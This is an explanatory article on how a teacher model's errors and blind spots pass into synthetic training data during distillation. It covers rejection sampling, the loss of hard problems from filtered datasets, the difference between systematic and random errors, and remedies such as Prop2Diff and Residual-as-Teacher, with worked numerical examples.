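# How a teacher model's limits pass into synthetic training data, and why splitting hard tasks or strengthening the teacher helps

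## How does one model write training data for another?

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes, wholly or partly, to train a language model. The model that writes or labels the examples is the *teacher* (some papers say "generator"), and the model that learns from them is the *student*. The teacher is usually a large model and the student a smaller one that costs less to run, though a model can also learn from its own output. *Distillation* means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or the probabilities behind them.

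Developers use models to write training data mainly because human writing is slow, scarce and expensive. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judges that synthetic data has "largely won" over human writing as a source of example answers to instructions, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. A teacher model is also most likely to struggle on those problems. The datasets have grown too. Lambert puts Alpaca, a popular instruction dataset from 2023, at 52,000 examples and about 10 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenThoughts3, from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens.

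### One pipeline from start to finish

In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that could test scientific hypotheses. Given a dataset and a question, it would choose a statistical test, run it in code, and report whether the data show an effect.

Published studies supply few problems that a machine can grade, so the team had a language model write tasks. Each task is a short program that simulates a dataset, together with a question about it. The program also runs the correct statistical test on its own data, which gives each task an answer key. The team made 8,642 tasks, varying the test, scientific setting, sample size and effect size. They also added missing or invalid values to some datasets that a careful analyst should notice.

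Then they prompted the teacher, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a random subset of the tasks. It followed a fixed routine: look over the data, look again in more detail, check the assumptions of the candidate test, run the analysis, and state a conclusion. Each attempt produced a *trace*, the written reasoning that precedes the answer, along with the code, the computer's output, and the answer itself. The whole record of an agent's attempt is called a *trajectory*, and the team collected 4,611 of them.

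The next step was to filter the trajectories, without checking the reasoning itself. A trajectory was kept only if its format was valid and its conclusion matched the answer key. Any p-value in it also had to fall on the same side of 0.05 as the correct one, and within a factor of ten of it. This left 3,851 trajectories, or 83.5%.

They then fine-tuned the student, which means they took a model that could already handle language and trained it further on this narrower set of examples. After that, they ran a round of reinforcement learning, in which the student attempted tasks itself and earned a reward for accurate p-values. The finished model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the team's benchmark, but its score reflects both imitation and reinforcement learning.

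Fine-tuning on text trains the student to predict the next token. At each position in an example, the student uses the preceding text to assign a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the student's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the student gave to that token. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so most of the adjustment comes from tokens to which the student gave a low probability. Miao and colleagues apply the penalty only to tokens that the teacher wrote, and use the task description and the computer's replies as context. If a trajectory that passed the filter contains a bad step, training makes the student more likely to produce that step, just as it does with the good steps.

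### Attempts, checks and coverage

A *single attempt* is one prompt and one answer, with no checking, retries or splitting of the task. People often call this "one-shot", as in *The New Superpower*, a blog post about getting a working podcast app from one prompt. But *What is one shot prompting?*, Gadesha's explainer for IBM, uses the phrase for a prompt that contains one worked example. A model given one example can still make ten attempts, so readers may need to check which sense a paper is using.

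A model's attempts at the same problem differ because it normally draws each token at random according to its probabilities. The *pass rate* is the share of those attempts that are correct. For *Aryabhata* (2025), a mathematics model for India's JEE entrance exam, the developers generated four attempts at each question, kept those whose final answer matched the known one, and grouped the questions by how many of the four were correct. They then trained on the easy groups first. A question with one correct attempt in four has a measured pass rate of 25%, though four attempts give only a rough estimate.

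*Rejection sampling* means drawing several answers and keeping only those that pass a check. Four answers per problem is on the low side, since Lambert reports that successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more.

The *verifier* is whatever does the checking. It can be an answer key, as in the hypothesis-testing pipeline. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), a paper on planning agents, uses a compiler and a plan validator to filter trajectories. Other pipelines use models. In *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), a recipe for agents that search with text and images, Claude Opus 4.6 made five attempts at each task. GPT-4o compared the final answers with the reference answers, and GPT-5.4 then checked the attempts that passed for poor tool use, faulty logic and pointless repetition. A model used as a verifier can be wrong, which is much less of a worry with a compiler.

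*Coverage* is the share of problems for which the dataset holds at least one accepted answer. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, compute it from M attempts at each problem, of which c are correct. If a pipeline draws only k of those attempts, the chance that it gets at least one correct answer is

1 − C(M − c, k) / C(M, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Coverage is the average of this quantity over all the problems. With four attempts and one correct, a single draw succeeds a quarter of the time, two draws succeed half the time, and four draws always succeed. So a teacher can have a poor pass rate and still cover a problem fully, provided that someone pays for the extra attempts and has a way to recognise the good one. If c is zero, the problem adds nothing at any k.

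Bansal and colleagues also track *false positives*, which are correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. A check on the final answer cannot detect these.

### Text, probabilities and scores

Text is only part of what a teacher can pass on. At every position the teacher has a probability for each possible token, and its text shows only the one that it happened to draw. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives 70% to Canberra and 25% to Sydney. One sampled example contains one city. In *logit distillation*, the student sees the 70 and the 25 together, and the penalty becomes a sum over the whole vocabulary:

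−Σ q(a) log π(a)

Here q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and π(a) is the student's. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that, for a fixed teacher, this expression equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The divergence is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

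Training on unfiltered text also pushes the student towards the teacher's distribution, but with more noise. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a technical post by Kevin Lu at the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that sampled sequences give an unbiased estimate of that distribution. Over thousands of samples, about a quarter of the examples would name Sydney, and a student that minimised the penalty would name it just as often. A filter changes this by removing some of the wrong answers before training.

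Both methods share the weakness that the student trains on passages the teacher wrote, but in use must continue from its own. An early mistake can put it in a position unlike any training example, where it is more likely to make another. In the theory of imitation learning, a learner that errs with a small probability ε at each of T steps can, in the worst case, build up a total loss that grows with εT². If an expert also corrects the learner in the situations it gets into, the growth can drop to εT. Lambert cautions that for language models this is an analogy and not a guarantee, though traces thousands of tokens long make the worry reasonable.

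*On-policy distillation* deals with the problem by having the student write the text while the teacher scores it token by token. In the common version, the score is the log of the teacher's probability for a token minus the log of the student's. Training then makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Thinking Machines gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student, a small Qwen model from Alibaba, treats it as arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger Qwen model, penalises the tokens that begin the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which is entirely predictable from the text before it.

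The method can also take little compute. The Qwen team reported a score of 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

The score measures only how closely the student matches the teacher, and it doesn't involve an answer key unless the developers add one. Thinking Machines calls it "unhackable", but only in the sense that a close match always means behaviour that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view". Song and Zheng also warn that a teacher that solves a problem well by itself may still give poor guidance when it has to judge what should follow a student's mistake.

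### Where developers use it

The most familiar use, and the one behind Alpaca, is instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests instead of continuing a passage. Reasoning traces are a later use, and they account for much of the growth in dataset size. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built *OpenThoughts*, one of the best-known reasoning datasets, by drawing 16 answers to each question from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model. It has 1.2 million examples in mathematics, code and science. Their student, with 7 billion parameters, reached 53% on the 2025 AIME, about 15 points above an earlier distilled model of similar size. They also tried several ways of filtering the answers, but none helped enough to justify a smaller dataset, so they skipped filtering and the dataset includes answers that nobody checked.

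For agents, which use tools over many steps, *Training the Orchestrator* describes the usual pattern as "a strong teacher acts, the student imitates". The filtered corpus in *OpenSearch-VL* contains 36,592 such trajectories, averaging 6.3 rounds of tool use each.

A large developer may use all of these methods to train one model. In October 2026 Meta released a 30-billion-parameter agent that can run on a consumer's machine, and described its training in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). The teacher was Muse Spark, a much more capable Meta model. The student first learned to match Muse Spark's token probabilities on web pages, code and other ordinary data. Later it trained on Muse Spark's trajectories, after Meta filtered them to keep only those with a reward above a threshold. The last stages combined reinforcement learning with training in which the student wrote its own attempts and Muse Spark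 scored them.

### What can hold a student back

When a student trained in this way gives wrong answers, the cause may lie in the teacher, in the data or in the student.

The teacher may fail at the task some or all of the time. In the hypothesis-testing pipeline, 760 of Claude's 4,611 trajectories failed the check against the answer key. Without the key, those 760 would have gone into the training set too.

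The data may also understate what the teacher can do. If the teacher solves a problem one time in twenty, a filtered dataset built from single attempts will usually omit it. Long, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation*, report that models tend to write monotonous examples without guidance, so a large dataset may have little variety. Stored token probabilities can also be incomplete. Meta kept only the 256 highest at each position, out of a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens, and spent the last 5% of pre-training on the actual text to correct the bias that this cut-off introduces.

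The student may also fail to learn what the data does contain. Thinking Machines cites a 2023 finding by Gudibande and colleagues that students can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. Size and training budget matter too. Song and Zheng describe cases in which a larger teacher produces a weaker student, an effect called the capacity gap.

The remedy depends on the cause. More attempts will not help with a problem the teacher never solves, and a better teacher may do little for a student already at its limit.

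The teacher's own errors are the hardest of these to reason about, because the training objective rewards the student for matching the teacher whether the teacher is right or wrong. An ideal student would give Sydney the same 25% as its teacher. Real pipelines depart from that ideal because verifiers remove some errors, students have knowledge from earlier training, and some of the teacher's mistakes vary from attempt to attempt while others recur on the same kind of input.

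## What goes wrong in the data when the teacher usually fails the task?

If the teacher usually fails the task and developers keep every answer, many of the answers in the dataset are wrong. If they keep only the answers that pass a check, most of the hard problems drop out. If the teacher also writes the problems, they tend to cluster around common topics, stock phrasings and tasks the teacher can already solve.

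Suppose a developer has 1,000 maths problems with known answers. The teacher attempts each problem four times, with a pass rate of 0.9 on 700 easy problems and 0.02 on the other 300.

If the developer keeps all 4,000 answers, about 1,456 of them (36%) are wrong. On the hard problems, the error rate is 98%.

If the developer filters instead, the easy problems contribute about 700 × 4 × 0.9 = 2,520 correct answers and the hard ones about 300 × 4 × 0.02 = 24. Hard problems made up 30% of the original set and now supply about 1% of the answers. The chance that a hard problem gets at least one correct answer in four attempts is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, so about 23 of the 300 keep any answers. Nearly all the easy problems keep at least one. A developer who checked the filtered data for mistakes would find none and could easily miss that it has almost no answers to the hard problems.

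### Wrong answers in unfiltered data

Measured error rates for real synthetic datasets are scarce. *Arrows of Math Reasoning Data Synthesis for Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a 40% error rate in existing synthetic maths data, based on random sampling. The paper does not name the datasets or give the sample size, so this figure is only a rough indication.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) measured factual errors in general documents rather than maths. A language model judged 10,000 synthetic and 10,000 real documents, and found errors in 15.1% of the synthetic ones and 1.8% of the real ones. About a third of the documents in each group, such as personal anecdotes, had no facts to check. Without those, the rates are roughly 23% and 3%. The synthetic figure fell from 15.1% to 8.7% when the pipeline started from more real text, so the error rate depends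 on the generator's source material as well as the kind of task.

Some teams accept these errors. OpenThoughts, for example, skipped filtering. But an average error rate can be misleading, because the wrong answers are concentrated in the problems where the teacher is weakest.

### Hard problems missing from filtered data

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured what filtering removes by examining MetaMathQA, a leading synthetic maths dataset at the time, whose answers came from GPT-3.5. The paper looked at the dataset's new answers to the training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems that humans had sorted into five levels of difficulty.

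Level 5, the hardest level, has the most problems in MATH. Yet MetaMathQA had no accepted answer for 51.1% of the Level 5 problems, and only 10.5% of its samples were answers to Level 5 problems. This gap is easy to miss because MetaMathQA covered 82.8% of MATH overall. As in the worked example, the gap arises because the usual method makes the same number of attempts at every problem, however unlikely each attempt is to succeed.

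Tong and colleagues then asked whether a teacher could solve the missing problems if it had more attempts. They used DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On a sample of 500 MATH test problems, it found a correct answer to about 90% once it had 100 or more attempts at each. That was encouraging enough to try two new ways of allocating attempts:

- *Uniform* keeps sampling until every problem has the same number of correct answers, which the team set at 40.
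- *Prop2Diff*, short for "proportional to difficulty", sets a higher target for problems that the teacher fails more often. The hardest problems have a target of 192 correct answers, and every problem should get at least one.

Under Prop2Diff, the average Level 5 problem had 107 answers and the average Level 1 problem had 14, whereas easier problems usually get more.

Either method could run forever on a problem that the teacher never solves, so the team capped the number of attempts per problem and kept whatever correct answers it had by then. With a cap of 2,048 attempts, over 90% of problems met the Uniform target, which took about 5 million attempts in total. Prop2Diff needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million total attempts to get the same share of problems to its target. The team's actual run used about 150 million attempts and 160 GPU-days of computing.

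The extra attempts closed most of the gap in coverage:

| Share of MATH training problems with an accepted answer | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 98.1% | 86.7% | 48.9% | 82.8% |
| Ordinary rejection sampling with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 99.6% | 95.2% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| Uniform and Prop2Diff | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

To test whether this affected student models, the team used ordinary rejection sampling with the same teacher to build a comparison dataset of about the same size, 590,000 examples. Llama3-8B averaged 35.2% across six maths benchmarks after training on the ordinary data, 38.7% with Uniform and 39.7% with Prop2Diff. Mistral-7B averaged 34.3%, 37.4% and 38.8%, in the same order. On the MATH test, both students scored nearly 7 points higher with Prop2Diff than with the ordinary data.

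The benefit was much smaller, about one point on average, for Llama3-70B and for DeepSeekMath-7B. The team suspects that these models had already learned most of what the training problems could teach. On GSM8K, an easier benchmark of school arithmetic, all four students did slightly worse with Prop2Diff than with the ordinary data.

In a smaller experiment, the team modified the ordinary dataset so that each hard problem had at least one correct answer, and this barely helped on MATH. A problem counts as covered once it has one accepted answer, but students seem to need many answers to a hard problem to learn from it.

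The main comparison is fair on dataset size but not on generation compute, since the new methods used far more attempts. Tong and colleagues reply that the dataset only has to be generated once, because many student models can train on it.

### What later work adds

Newer teachers and problem sets show the same split. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled a Qwen maths model on DeepMath, a harder collection. The model was almost always right on about 40% of the problems and almost always wrong on about 18%. Their pipeline makes 16 attempts at each problem and drops any problem with no correct answer, so the resulting dataset still favours problems the teacher can solve. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to reduce this bias with less compute. The teacher makes two attempts at every problem, then ten at those it has not solved, then a hundred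 at those still unsolved.

Filters can also remove hard problems that the teacher did solve. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025) studied coding data in which a model writes both the solutions and the tests that check them. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one improved the student by about 3 points, but requiring more than two made it worse. Another model's difficulty ratings of the surviving problems showed that the stricter filters had disproportionately removed hard ones. This is partly because the tests can be faulty, and a correct solution to a complicated problem may fail a bad test.

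The same team then varied difficulty directly. A model trained on 40% hard and 20% easy problems scored 6 points higher than one trained with those proportions swapped, even though a solution needed to pass only 60% of its tests to be included. This gain was larger than any they got from improving the tests, which suggests that losing hard problems can do more harm than including some wrong answers.

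Whether complex training data helps students more than simple data depends on the teacher. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write training data in several subjects and split the data by complexity. In school arithmetic, where the teacher scores 88%, students trained on the complex half scored about 10 points higher than those trained on the simple half. On law exam questions, where the teacher scores 57%, adding more data improved the student only when the data was simple. The team attributes this to the teacher's lower accuracy on complex legal questions, which is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

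An apparent counterexample comes from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own successes and failures, so a problem it never solves gives it nothing to reinforce. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), small models trained this way on only the three easier levels of MATH matched or beat models trained on all five, including on some of the hard problems. A student with a teacher can learn even from a problem it never solves. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that harder training problems often gave better results, even when the student's accuracy on the training problem stayed at 0%, because the teacher's scores still gave it information about each token.

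### When more attempts stop helping

If the pass rate on a problem is p, the chance of at least one correct answer in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a teacher solves a task on 2% of its attempts (p = 0.02), its chance of at least one success is 8% with four attempts, 64% with 50 and 90% with 114. If p = 0, the chance stays at zero however many attempts it makes.

This difference may not show up in an average pass rate. In the worked example, the 300 hard problems might all have a pass rate of 0.02, or 60 of them might have a pass rate of 0.1 while the other 240 are impossible for this teacher. Four attempts per problem would give about 24 correct answers in both cases, so the developer could hardly tell them apart. With 114 attempts per problem, the teacher would get at least one correct answer on about 270 problems in the first case but only 60 in the second, and more attempts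 would not increase the 60.

A run of failures does not show whether the teacher cannot solve a problem or only rarely solves it. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a problem with a 5% pass rate is almost certain to yield a correct answer within 256 attempts but will often yield none in eight. (The chance of eight straight failures is 0.95⁸, about two in three.) In *Projected Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-8B failed all 16 attempts on 1,991 of 12,000 MATH problems, or 16.6%, although 70% of its attempts overall were correct. Many of those 1,991 may be solvable, since a model will fail a problem with a 2% pass rate 16 times running 72% of the time. An older model, OLMo-2-7B, had about twice as many such problems in the same benchmark, so how hard a problem is depends on the model.

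In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 DeepMath problems that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed in all 128 attempts, then gave the model another 128 attempts at each. It solved 19% of them, so its pass rate on at least those problems was low but not zero. The other 81% remained unsolved after 256 attempts each.

Part of the problem is that repeated attempts are often near-duplicates. The model changes some wording but tries the same idea and fails in the same way. When Labiad and colleagues supplied different hints from a specially trained smaller model, the share of tasks solved rose to 39.2% with the same number of attempts. A pass rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a model that never solves a task with one prompt may solve it with another.

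The teacher fails every attempt at some problems because the answer key is wrong. *Magistral* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, reports removing problems where the model consistently agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference, because the reference was then more likely to be wrong. Extra attempts at such problems would do harm, since only wrong answers can match a wrong key.

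Extra attempts also make it more likely that an accepted answer is a false positive, with invalid reasoning behind it. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, show why this gets worse as problems get harder. Let α be the chance that an attempt is truly correct and ε the chance that a bad attempt passes the check. The share of accepted answers that are bad is then

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

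If ε is 5%, fewer than 1% of accepted answers are bad when α is 0.9, but 71% are bad when α is 0.02. Rao and colleagues had human experts re-mark a sample of accepted answers. The experts judged 28% to be false positives on the easiest group of problems and 49% on problems that needed five to eight attempts. By that standard, many of the 24 hard answers in the worked example may be unsound.

### Problems that the teacher writes

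The problems discussed so far came from sources other than the teacher, usually people. When the teacher also writes the problems, its tendencies shape both the problems and the answers.

Divekar and Durrett (2024), in *SynthesizRR*, looked at the common method of showing a model a few examples and sampling more from the same prompt. Across thousands of samples, they saw repetition, a bias towards popular people and places, and a style unlike human writing. More sampling does not fix this, because every sample comes from the same distribution. They instead put a different real document, such as a news article or a product description, into each prompt. On six text-classification tasks, this made the data more varied and closer to human writing, and the students trained on it did better.

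Topics can go missing before the teacher writes any examples. Davidson and colleagues asked Gemini to map out subjects as trees of topics and subtopics, and compared the results with six trees made by human experts. Gemini recovered about half of what the experts had listed when it expanded the topics directly, and about three quarters when it made several proposals, then criticised and merged them. A dataset built from the direct version would have had no prompts aimed at the missing half.

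Human data has gaps too. By the same team's measure, real benchmark datasets almost always covered less of their subject than synthetic data that the model had planned with these trees. But the model also produced the set of topics used for that comparison, so any topics it left out could not lower the synthetic data's score.

The evidence on difficulty is more mixed than the evidence on variety. Chen and colleagues had a model write maths programs to turn into word problems, but the programs were often too simple, so they had to have a model add constraints or variables to each one. *QueST* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write hard coding problems by having it write eight problems for each prompt and training it on the hardest one.

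Before doing that, they checked that hard generated problems were worth having. They trained students on different selections of 3,000 problems from a pool of 50,000 generated ones. Students trained on the hardest problems scored 39.3% on a coding benchmark, compared with 36.3% for those trained on a random selection and 32.4% for those trained on the easiest. The hardest problems also had longer solutions, but length doesn't seem to explain the gain, because problems of middling difficulty had solutions of nearly the same length and students trained on them did no better than with the random selection.

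The method can score hard problems as easy. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write several programs for each problem and ran them on the same inputs. The difficulty score is one minus the average share of programs that agree with the most common output, so it is zero when all the programs agree. This works when the wrong answers differ from each other, and Deng and colleagues found that they usually do. But they also found problems on which a model fails often and reaches nearly the same wrong answer each time. Those problems would get low difficulty scores, and a pipeline that keeps only high scores would discard them.

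Some generated problems are too easy, but others are never solved. In *SwS* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote competition-style problems, and four models of between 3 and 32 billion parameters tried them. Only about 35% of the problems were in the useful middle range, where a model got between 25% and 75% of its attempts right. The two largest groups were problems that a model always solved and problems that it never solved. A problem in the second group could be very hard, badly posed or paired with a wrong answer, and the pass rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. *SAND-Math* (2025) describes a pipeline built to produce olympiad-level problems, and reports that its output is harder than earlier synthetic sets and comparable to popular collections of real problems. So generated problems tend to be easy by default, but developers can correct this with effort.

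A more striking result is weak evidence. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) asked GPT-4o to write 385 "Hard" programming problems and then rate them, and it rated 384 as "Medium". But its ratings are unreliable. They matched the official difficulty label on only 38% of real problems, and GPT-4o rated 83% of the real Hard ones as "Easy". It therefore rated its own problems as harder than most real Hard ones.

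Even when a teacher writes hard problems, checking can remove them. A new problem has no answer key, and in many pipelines the teacher has to produce one. Davidson and colleagues had Gemini judge its own question-and-answer pairs, asking separately whether each answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. Gemini rejected between 2% and 9% of the pairs in four of the subjects, but 61% in law, where it was weakest. In a separate test on MATH, the answers it rejected tended to belong to problems it rated as more complex, even among problems that humans had placed at the same level. Developers can avoid this by working backwards from a known answer to a problem, or by using votes and outside verifiers. Otherwise, a problem beyond the teacher's ability either drops out or enters the dataset with an answer that is probably wrong.

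## Which teacher errors average out, and which does the student learn?

How much a teacher's wrong answers harm a student depends on whether they follow a pattern. *Random errors* vary from attempt to attempt or between similar inputs, so they push the student in different directions and tend to cancel out over many examples. *Systematic errors* recur on the same kind of input, so the student learns them, and more examples reinforce them.

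### Bias and noise in linear regression

The arithmetic is simplest for linear regression, which Cui and Pei (2026) analyse in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x, but the teacher has learned y = 1.5x. When asked about an input x, it answers 1.5x plus some random noise ε, which averages zero and has variance σ_T². The student sees N of these answers and fits the line with the smallest squared error. Its slope is

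Σxy / Σx² = 1.5 + Σxε / Σx²

On average the noise contributes nothing, so the student's slope centres on 1.5, with variance σ_T² / Σx². If the inputs are scaled so that x² averages 1, then Σx² equals N, and the student's expected squared error on new inputs is

(1.5 − 2)² + σ_T²/N + σ_η²

The *bias* term, (1.5 − 2)² = 0.25, is the squared difference between the teacher's slope and the true one. The *noise* term, σ_T²/N, comes from the scatter in the teacher's answers and shrinks as the number of examples grows. The last term, σ_η², is noise in the true values that no model could predict.

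If the noise variance is 1, the expected error, excluding the irreducible part, is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 with 10 examples. It falls to 0.251 with 1,000 examples and remains just above 0.25 with a million.

Cui and Pei's theorem covers any number of input variables:

(1/n)‖X_test(θ_T − θ\*)‖² + σ_T² · (1/n) tr(X_test(XᵀX)⁻¹X_testᵀ) + σ_η²

Here θ_T and θ\* are the teacher's coefficients and the true ones, X holds the training inputs, and X_test holds the n test inputs. The bias term does not contain X, so collecting more training data cannot reduce it. The expression beginning with tr (the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) corresponds to 1/N.

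A developer can also ask the teacher k times about each input and train on the average answer. This divides the noise variance by k, so with 10 inputs and five answers to each, the noise term falls from 0.1 to 0.02, while the bias term stays at 0.25. Cui and Pei prove that the average is the best unbiased estimate of the teacher's underlying output, which here is 1.5x. In this simple case, five answers to each of 10 inputs work as well as one answer to each of 50 similar inputs, so asking repeatedly mainly helps when inputs are scarce.

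They also tried this on language models, with a small GPT-2 teacher, an even smaller student and a set of biomedical questions. Training on five sampled answers per question instead of one raised the similarity between the student's answers and the reference answers from 0.319 to 0.353. The gain fits the theory, but these models are too old and weak for its size to mean much.

### Scattered and patterned mistakes in real labels

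*Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (Fujimura, Dohi and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer case with a real teacher. The researchers showed GPT-4o plots of artificial signals and asked it to pick the shape of each from ten options, such as linear increase, cubic or sigmoid (an S-shaped curve). It labelled 81.7% of the 9,000 training signals correctly. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 93.1% on new signals, compared with 80.2% for GPT-4o.

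The student beat its teacher by 13 points. But when the team trained students on the true labels with 20% replaced by random wrong ones, those students scored 99.5%. GPT-4o's labels had nearly the same error rate, so most of the difference between the students' scores must come from the pattern in GPT-4o's mistakes.

The cubic signals show that pattern. GPT-4o mislabelled some of them as concave, convex or Gaussian, but those signals resembled other cubic signals it had labelled correctly, which limited the damage to the student. But in one cluster of cubic signals, GPT-4o answered "sigmoid" most of the time, and the student learned to do the same.

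GPT-4o labelled each signal only once, at the setting that removes most random variation, so the mistakes that cancelled did so across similar signals, not across repeated attempts at one signal. An error acts as noise for the student if nothing in the input predicts it.

Random errors can still hurt the student if there are enough of them. When only 40% of the labels were correct, the student's accuracy averaged 47.2% and varied widely between runs. An ideal learner would have found the correct label every time, because it was still by far the most common label for each class, while each wrong label made up less than 7%.

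### When imitation succeeds and the task fails

During distillation, developers usually watch how closely the student matches the teacher. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, built a model of what this can hide. It has a true rule t₀, a teacher t and a student s, all of them small neural networks, and it uses these measures:

- The imitation error is E_ts = ½ E[(t − s)²].
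- The true error is E_t₀s = ½ E[(t₀ − s)²].
- The gap is Δ = E_t₀s − E_ts.

E[ ] means the average over inputs, and the ½ is a convention.

The true rule depends on three hidden factors, but the teacher can represent only two. The number δ_miss sets how strongly the missing factor affects the truth. Training adjusts the student using only t − s, and the missing factor appears in neither term. Raising δ_miss therefore changes neither the training updates nor the imitation error, but Hara and Hino prove that it increases the true error.

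The same is true of the straight-line example. A student that perfectly copies the teacher's slope of 1.5 has zero imitation error, but its true error is 0.125 if the true slope is 2 and 1.125 if the true slope is 3. A developer who saw only the distillation loss could not tell these cases apart, because the loss would fall to zero in both.

The result is nearly true by construction, since the model keeps the missing factor out of training. The calculations are more useful for showing how large the problem can get and what makes it worse. In the worst case that Hara and Hino plotted, the gap reached about 0.27, while the imitation error of large students was about 0.09. The gap grew with the complexity of the true rule, because the missing factor feeds into every unit of that rule. It hardly changed with student size, so a bigger student would copy the teacher better but still miss the same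 part of the task.

Measuring the gap requires correct answers, at least for a test set. With these, a developer can tell whether a student is failing to copy its teacher, and may need more capacity, or is faithfully copying the teacher's errors.

The gap can also be written as

Δ = E_t₀t + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)]

where E_t₀t is the teacher's own error. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, t − s is zero and the gap equals the teacher's error. The other average is negative when the student tends to depart from the teacher in the direction of the truth, as it would with a slope of 1.7 in the example. A student can beat its teacher only by departing from it in this way, so something other than the teacher's answers has to push it there.

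### Residual-as-Teacher

True answers can provide that push. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) considers a developer who has true answers for one set of inputs (the source data) but needs the student to work on another set without answers (the target data). Ordinarily, the developer would fit a teacher to the source data and train the student to match the teacher's predictions on the target inputs. Any bias in the teacher would pass straight to the student.

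Their method uses the teacher to estimate the student's mistakes instead:

1. Run the student on the source inputs and subtract the true answers from its predictions. The differences are the *residuals*.
2. Refit the teacher to predict these residuals.
3. Use the refitted teacher to estimate the student's residuals on the target inputs.
4. Subtract some or all of each estimate from the student's prediction, refit the student to the corrected values, and repeat.

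Suppose the teacher in the straight-line example shrinks every slope by a quarter, which is how it turned 2 into 1.5. If the student starts with a slope of 0, its residuals have a slope of −2. The teacher estimates −1.5, so the student moves to 1.5, where ordinary imitation would end. In the next round the residual slope is −0.5, the teacher estimates −0.375, and the student moves to 1.875. After another round it is at about 1.97. The student keeps improving because the teacher's bias, though unchanged, applies to a smaller error each round.

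Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the difference can be large. They construct a class of problems in which the teacher and student both use kernel ridge regression, a curve-fitting method that penalizes roughness. Ordinary imitation leaves an error that does not shrink to zero as source data grows, however the developer tunes the student. With suitable tuning, the error under Residual-as-Teacher falls at the best rate any method could achieve.

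The method requires true answers for the source data, the same relationship between inputs and answers in both sets, and a teacher that the developer can refit in every round. Its main guarantees also require a convex objective, roughly one with no false low points to get stuck in. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition, although small ones behaved similarly in the experiments. A developer with only API access to a large language model usually can't refit it this way, and it is unclear what the residual between two pieces of text would be.

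The teacher must also detect at least part of the student's error. A teacher that cannot represent one factor, like Hara and Hino's, would estimate no residual from that factor, so further rounds would not help.

In a test on photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, the labelled images were clean and the target images were pixelated or blurred. Ordinary imitation had a slightly lower loss than Residual-as-Teacher when the corruption was light, but Residual-as-Teacher did better when it was heavy, most clearly with the more biased of two teachers.

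### Cancelling scattered mistakes

A student can also beat its teacher without any true answers if the teacher's mistakes are scattered enough. The student that, like its teacher, names Sydney as Australia's capital a quarter of the time would name Canberra every time if the developer always took its most probable answer.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a student model outperforming every expert who produced its training data. The paper proves that ordinary sampling cannot achieve this when every expert is equally likely to answer any input, because the student's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best of them. Lowering the sampling *temperature* concentrates the student's choices on its most probable answers, which acts like a majority vote. The student can then outperform the best expert if, and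 only if, always choosing the most probable answer would beat that expert. A student can outperform even a single expert this way if the expert's only errors are slips made uniformly at random.

Suppose a teacher answers a five-option question correctly 40% of the time. A student learns the teacher's answer probabilities, but its temperature is so low that it always chooses the most probable option. If the teacher's mistakes are spread evenly, each wrong option gets 15% and the student is always right. If they all go to one wrong option, that option gets 60% and the student is always wrong.

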